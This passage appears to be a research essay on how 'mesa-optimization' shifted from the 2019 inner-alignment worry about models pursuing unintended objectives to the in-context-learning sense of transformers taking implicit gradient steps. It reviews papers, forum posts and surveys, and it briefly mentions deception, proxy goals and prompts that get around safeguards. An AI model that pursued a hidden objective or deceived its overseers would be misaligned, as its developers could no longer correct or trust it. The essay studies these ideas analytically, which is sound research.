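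Unlike earlier versions, this result doesn't require linear attention. It holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, and Dherin and colleagues point out that it also holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention. They call the update implicit because the model never calculates it. The model processes the prompt normally, and the update describes a different calculation that gives the same result.

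Adding the context one token at a time gives a series of updates, and Dherin and colleagues show that each is a gradient step on some loss. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra alone, because any sequence of changes can be written that way. For example, if the temperature $w$ on three days is 12, 15 and 11 degrees, the changes are gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $-3w$ and then on the loss $4w$. The gradient form is informative only when the loss could have been specified in advance. With linear attention and suitable weights, the loss is the squared error on the examples, and this recovers the 2022 construction.

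The argument for softmax attention relies on an experiment that compared the implicit updates of a transformer trained on linear regression with the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples. Both lowered the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. This supports the claim that the prompt acts much like a gradient step, but only for problems like linear regression, where the match was already fairly good.

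The update $\Delta W$ also depends on the query token, whereas in the toy networks the prompt yields one small model that applies to any query, as one would expect if the network had learned something from the examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in a sequence and likewise finds a different update for each. Dherin and colleagues combined the updates for many queries into one fixed update that worked approximately for new queries, but they again tested this on regression.

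Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the equivalence to real language models. They asked Google's Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. When they replaced the prompt with changes to the weights, they got almost exactly the same output probabilities. However, they had to calculate new weights for every token, and their procedure first runs the model with the prompt to record what each layer should produce. The match shows that the algebra works in a full-size model, but it can't show that the model learns by updating, because they worked out the update from the model's own response to the prompt. They also note that infinitely many other updates would have had the same effect.

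*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) makes a similar connection to reinforcement learning. Kaneko and Baldwin studied prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts at a task and their scores. They constructed attention weights that give high-scoring attempts more influence, much as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does. The correspondence is exact only under their simplifying conditions, so the claim that it holds for ordinary language models depends on how closely the measurements match, as in the earlier work.

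### Nearest neighbors or gradient descent?

The newest direct comparison involves no fine-tuning of the language model. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B between 1 and 30 labeled texts from six datasets, and gave the same texts to two simple classifiers. One was logistic regression, a linear model that gradient descent can train. The other was the nearest-neighbor method, which chooses the most common label among the examples closest to the new text.

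When the examples were highly relevant to the new text, the language models behaved much like both classifiers. On news topics with ten examples, all five methods were right 88% or 89% of the time and mostly gave the same answers. On average, the language models agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbor method, and Narnoli and Surdeanu took this as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbors than like gradient descent. When the examples were less relevant, the language models did much better than either classifier. On movie reviews with ten examples, the classifiers were right 72% and 73% of the time, and the language models between 90% and 93%. Narnoli and Surdeanu think the models probably fall back on what they learned in training.

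The two classifiers are less different than this comparison suggests. As in the 2022 construction, a single gradient step from zero lets each example affect the prediction in proportion to its similarity to the new text. With labels of +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, the prediction is a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity. If a positive example has a similarity of 0.9 and two negative ones have 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.4 and the prediction is positive. The first step of logistic regression from zero gives the same vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu compared the language models with a fully trained logistic regression, so their result is evidence against the models fitting the examples thoroughly, but little evidence about whether they take a single gradient step. They also caution that more complex classifiers trained by gradient descent might give different results.

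There is also some evidence for gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that rare examples influence a language model more than common ones, as they do in people. A learner driven by its errors would behave this way, because a surprising example produces a larger error and therefore a larger update. But a Bayesian learner also changes its beliefs more after a surprising observation, so the finding doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference.

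In August 2026, *The Illusion of Replacement* still described the theory of in-context learning as unsettled, even for the simple functions on which transformers do well. Most direct tests on language models compare their outputs or activations with those of another method, and several methods fit about equally well. A stronger test would identify which activations hold the supposed inner model while a language model reads a prompt, change them, and check whether the language model's later answers change as a gradient step predicts.

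## What confusion the double meaning caused

The 2022 and 2023 papers gave "mesa-optimizer" a new meaning while the old one stayed in use, so some misunderstanding was likely. Several authors have written sentences that conflate the two meanings, and anyone can check those sentences. But people rarely explain how they came to misread something, so blaming the shared word is nearly always an inference.

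### Expecting an unintended objective

Blaine's blog post is unusually open about its author's hope of finding "an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild". Blaine had heard a theory that GPT learns from its prompt by gradient descent, which would make it one. The post describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that training discovers and that optimizes "an objective other than the training objective". That was the worry in 2019, but the 2019 definition also allows the two objectives to match. Von Oswald and colleagues had not claimed in their abstract to have found a model with a different objective.

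So Blaine probably brought an expectation from safety research to a paper about regression. But most of the disappointment in the post came from skimming the abstract, taking "Transformers" to mean models like GPT, and then finding small networks trained on numerical problems. Blaine could have made that mistake even if the paper hadn't used the term "mesa-optimization".

One commenter under Chan's forum summary wrote that, if the result was true, stories of how attention models learn to be deceptive were simpler than they had seemed. The experiments don't bear on deception, which would require a model to have some idea of its own training. The commenter gave no reasons and may have meant only that training can find an optimization algorithm more easily than people had assumed. This was also Dalrymple's more careful claim, and the experiments support it.

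A clearer case is *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of methods for working out what happens inside neural networks. It suggests that these methods could provide concrete evidence for theoretical risks, including mesa-optimization, which it explains as "the emergence of unintended subagents within the model". It cites the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and a 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, but neither fits that description. Hubinger and colleagues had warned against picturing a subagent, and the optimizers in the later work fit a matrix to a few vectors. The review claims only that interpretability research could find a subagent, not that anyone has. When it later recommends looking for optimization or search processes inside networks, it cites other work, even though the learned gradient step was a well-examined example of such a process.

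In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) ask whether existing models have internally represented goals. In a later revision, they added that von Oswald and colleagues had discovered "internally-represented objectives" in transformers, along with a simple optimization algorithm. By their definition, a model plans toward such goals if it chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to favored outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead, and uses another to estimate the reward. The transformers in the regression experiments do not predict the consequences of their behavior in this way.

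An objective in the regression sense has therefore ended up in a list of evidence about goals. Chan knew the 2022 result well, having summarized it on the forum. The passage doesn't use the word "mesa-optimization". The ambiguity is in "objective", which machine learning researchers use for any function that an algorithm minimizes. It barely weakens the argument, because Ngo and colleagues immediately add that they needn't take a firm stance on existing networks and only need such goals to become much more common over time.

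The governance paper *Institutional AI* relies more on the connection. It presents mesa-optimization as a structural problem because safety measures designed for the training objective may not work for one the model develops internally. Its next sentence cites the 2022 paper for exploring the "mathematical possibility" of this hypothesis, then four papers on in-context learning, including Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads. The mathematics in the 2022 paper doesn't address whether a transformer could pursue an objective that conflicts with its training.

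*Institutional AI* also says a model may internalize "proxy goals acquired in-context". Hubinger and colleagues meant proxy goals that a model would acquire in training, not from a prompt. The paper probably merges the two meanings here, although the wording may just be careless.

The opposite mistake would be to argue that mesa-optimizers are harmless because the ones in these experiments only do regression. There seems to be no published example of this argument. The forum reader who wrote that most functions are safe to optimize came closest, but still thought an optimizer with a consequentialist objective would be dangerous.

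### Surveys and textbooks

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) follows the 2019 paper closely when it introduces mesa-optimizers in its chapter on inner alignment, but it gets one word of the definition wrong. It defines a mesa-optimizer as searching according to an "explicitly specified" objective function, while the 2019 definition uses "explicitly represented". "Specified" is misleading because nobody specifies a mesa-objective.

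The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* also keeps the 2019 sense. It adds that mesa-optimizers can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. This is a fair account of the 2019 arguments, which don't depend on reinforcement learning. But a student who then read that transformers become mesa-optimizers when they learn to predict the next element of a sequence could easily take this as confirmation of the textbook's warning.

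*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, uses the in-context sense instead. A subsection discusses whether in-context learning is due to mesa-optimization or sophisticated pattern matching. It cites the 2019 and 2023 papers together for the idea that training can make a transformer's weights represent a second optimization algorithm and its objective. One of its open questions is "for which mesa-objectives do transformers support mesa-optimization?"

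The survey's question is about which learning problems a transformer can solve in context, but someone who knew only the 2019 paper would think it was about the goals a model might come to pursue. One example of in-context learning that the survey mentions is a proof by Bai and colleagues that a single transformer can choose between a regression and a classification algorithm, depending on the examples in its prompt. This transformer can change its mesa-objective, in the in-context sense, from one prompt to the next, which makes it more useful. A model whose mesa-objective in the 2019 sense changed with the prompt would be very hard to align.

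The survey does treat in-context learning as a safety problem, but for other reasons. People can use examples in a prompt to get around a model's safeguards, and developers who don't understand how a model learns from its prompt can't predict what it might learn to do after release. Neither problem requires a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. So by 2024 the newer meaning appeared in alignment researchers' own surveys, in a discussion that left out the original worry.

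### Who proposed the hypothesis?

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues wrote about learned models in general and made no claim about how transformers learn from prompts. The GPT-3 paper, which made in-context learning well known, came out in 2020. But later papers gradually attributed such a claim to the 2019 paper.

Von Oswald and colleagues' 2022 paper credits the 2019 paper with naming the concept of an optimizer that emerges in a learned network, "such as a Transformer". The transformer example is their own, but a reader could take it for part of the 2019 idea. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms* is clearer, because there they take the terminology from the 2019 paper but present the hypothesis about transformers as their own.

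Zheng and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the "popular hypothesis" in their introduction, but a few pages later they correctly cite the 2023 paper for it. They also count earlier experiments on regression prompts as evidence for the hypothesis, even some by researchers who hadn't used the term.

Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, get the attribution right but mix up the theories. They study TabPFN, a transformer that classifies tables of numerical data, to explain how such models learn in context. Their definition of mesa-optimization begins like the 2019 paper's and continues like the two-step definition of 2023. They then borrow the 2019 paper's reasons for expecting mesa-optimizers, including the bias toward simple models and statefulness, which lets a model run longer computations by saving intermediate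 results and returning to them later.

The combination is inconsistent. Lourenço and colleagues write that mesa-optimization doesn't happen in recurrent networks, even those with as many weights as a transformer. But recurrent networks are the standard example of models that carry a state from one step to the next, so the argument from statefulness should apply to them at least as well. RL², one of the 2019 paper's examples, used a recurrent network. For their claim about recurrent networks, Lourenço and colleagues cite the same work as for the effect of natural data on in-context learning. They seem to have mistaken a difference in how well networks learn in context for a difference in whether those networks contain an optimizer.

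They also call in-context learning in transformers emergent, because neither the architecture nor the training objective was designed for it. That description is reasonable for GPT-3 but doesn't fit TabPFN, whose developers trained it on about nine million synthetic datasets so that it could classify new ones in a single forward pass.

### "Meta" and "mesa"

In December 2022, Dai and colleagues called trained GPT models "meta-optimizers", and von Oswald and colleagues called trained transformers "mesa-optimizers". Both groups meant that a model does something like gradient descent on its prompt, although the two prefixes are opposites in the 2019 paper.

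In the regression experiments, the transformer is a mesa-optimizer or a base optimizer, depending on which level one starts from. It isn't a meta-optimizer in either case, because the small model it produces doesn't optimize anything. Dai and colleagues probably took the prefix "meta-" from meta-learning, not from the 2019 paper. Brown and colleagues had earlier used meta-learning as a framework to describe in-context learning.

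Writers soon confused mesa-optimization with meta-optimization. When Dai and colleagues made their claim about meta-optimizers, Blaine objected that they hadn't shown that language models are mesa-optimizers. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), which von Oswald co-wrote, gives mesa-optimization as another name for "implicit meta-optimization" and cites the 2019 paper, even though that paper had distinguished the two. In August 2026, *The Illusion of Replacement* still listed "implicit meta-optimization" as one way researchers have described the idea that transformers run a known algorithm in the forward pass.

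Lourenço and colleagues give the prefix yet another meaning. They use "mesa" to mean going down into the content and breaking it into smaller and smaller pieces, and they say that learning in context involves both "mesa- and meta-processes". Neither of the usual senses of "mesa-optimizer" requires breaking anything down.

### How much harm was done?

These mistakes don't seem to have spoiled any experiment or proof. Lourenço and colleagues gave TabPFN a simple memory of recent and older examples and tested it on streams of data whose patterns change over time. It averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the best of the older methods. Neither this result nor Zheng and colleagues' theorems depend on the name given to the learning process.

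Most of the technical papers cite the 2019 paper and define the word early, so a careful reader can tell which meaning they intend. On the forum, the correction came quickly, and later readers of Chan's summary could see both Dalrymple's headline and Nostalgebraist's objection.

The new use of "mesa-optimization" also had a benefit. The 2022 paper tied an abstract idea to particular matrices and tested whether the trained layer matched them. Von Oswald and colleagues could have done this without the term, but using it probably helped the result reach alignment researchers, who then had to define "search" and "objective" more precisely.

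This defense works best for people who read the original papers. Surveys and governance papers are largely for people who won't, and they can cite a paper without including its definition of the term. *Institutional AI*, for example, says that mathematical work has developed the hypothesis of divergent objectives. A policy researcher who reads this has little reason to suspect that the work is about regression. Nobody seems to have studied whether such citations have changed anyone's view of the risk.

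There is little public evidence of whether peer reviewers noticed the problem. Von Oswald and colleagues presented *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms* at a 2024 ICLR workshop, but the conference page includes the abstract and no reviews.

### Other names

Several other terms were available, and some are now in use. They differ in which of these three examples they cover: the trained layer that takes a gradient step, the mesa-layer with its hand-coded solver, and a hypothetical network that has learned to plan its moves in a game.

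| Term | Trained gradient step | Hand-coded solver | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesa-learner | doubtful | no | no |
| Learned search | doubtful | no | yes |
| In-context optimization | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| Learned algorithm | yes | no | yes |
| Test-time training | yes | yes | no |

"Mesa-learner" avoids the dispute over what an optimizer is, but a layer that can only take one step of linear regression hardly meets Demski's requirement of a general-purpose learning algorithm. The term doesn't seem to have spread much beyond the 2020 discussion. "Learned search" is closer to what worried Hubinger and colleagues, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes an effort called "searching for search" to find such processes. "Learned search" describes a planner better than a gradient step, which doesn't compare alternatives, and the term doesn't seem to have been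 widely adopted in recent work on in-context learning.

"In-context optimization" is a plainer description. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) uses it as a heading for work on transformers that estimate regression weights in several steps. The transformer writes out its current estimate, reads it back and improves it:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,X^{\top}(Xw_k - y).$$

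Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ holds their outputs. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates would be 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Unlike in the 2022 experiments, the small model's weight appears in the output, and each step takes a new forward pass. The term covers both arrangements and doesn't imply that the optimizer was unintended, so it may be the best replacement for the in-context sense. It is still somewhat ambiguous, because Lourenço and colleagues use the similar phrase "context optimization" for choosing which examples to put in the prompt.

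Other recent papers use "learned optimization" instead. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the view of the forward pass as "a learned optimization procedure", and *Foundational Challenges* had already treated "learned optimization" as a synonym for mesa-optimization. The phrase doesn't separate the two meanings, because it comes from the title of the 2019 paper. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses "gradient descent emulation", which is a weaker claim, since a model can emulate an algorithm without working the same way inside. But the name is too narrow for the paper's own examples, which include ridge regression, a problem that can be solved exactly without gradient descent.

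The term "learned algorithm" assumes the least, since it would still be accurate if the procedure turned out not to be optimization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes in-context learning in these terms, much as Garg and colleagues had in 2022. The weaker assumption may matter for large models. *When Context Sticks* cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that learning from a few examples in larger language models depends mainly on the attention heads that carry function vectors.

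People who design network layers now usually say "test-time training", and "Mesa" has become the name of one such layer. The MesaNet paper by von Oswald and colleagues lists "Mesa" and a variant, "Hawk-Mesa", as architectures alongside the transformer in its results tables.
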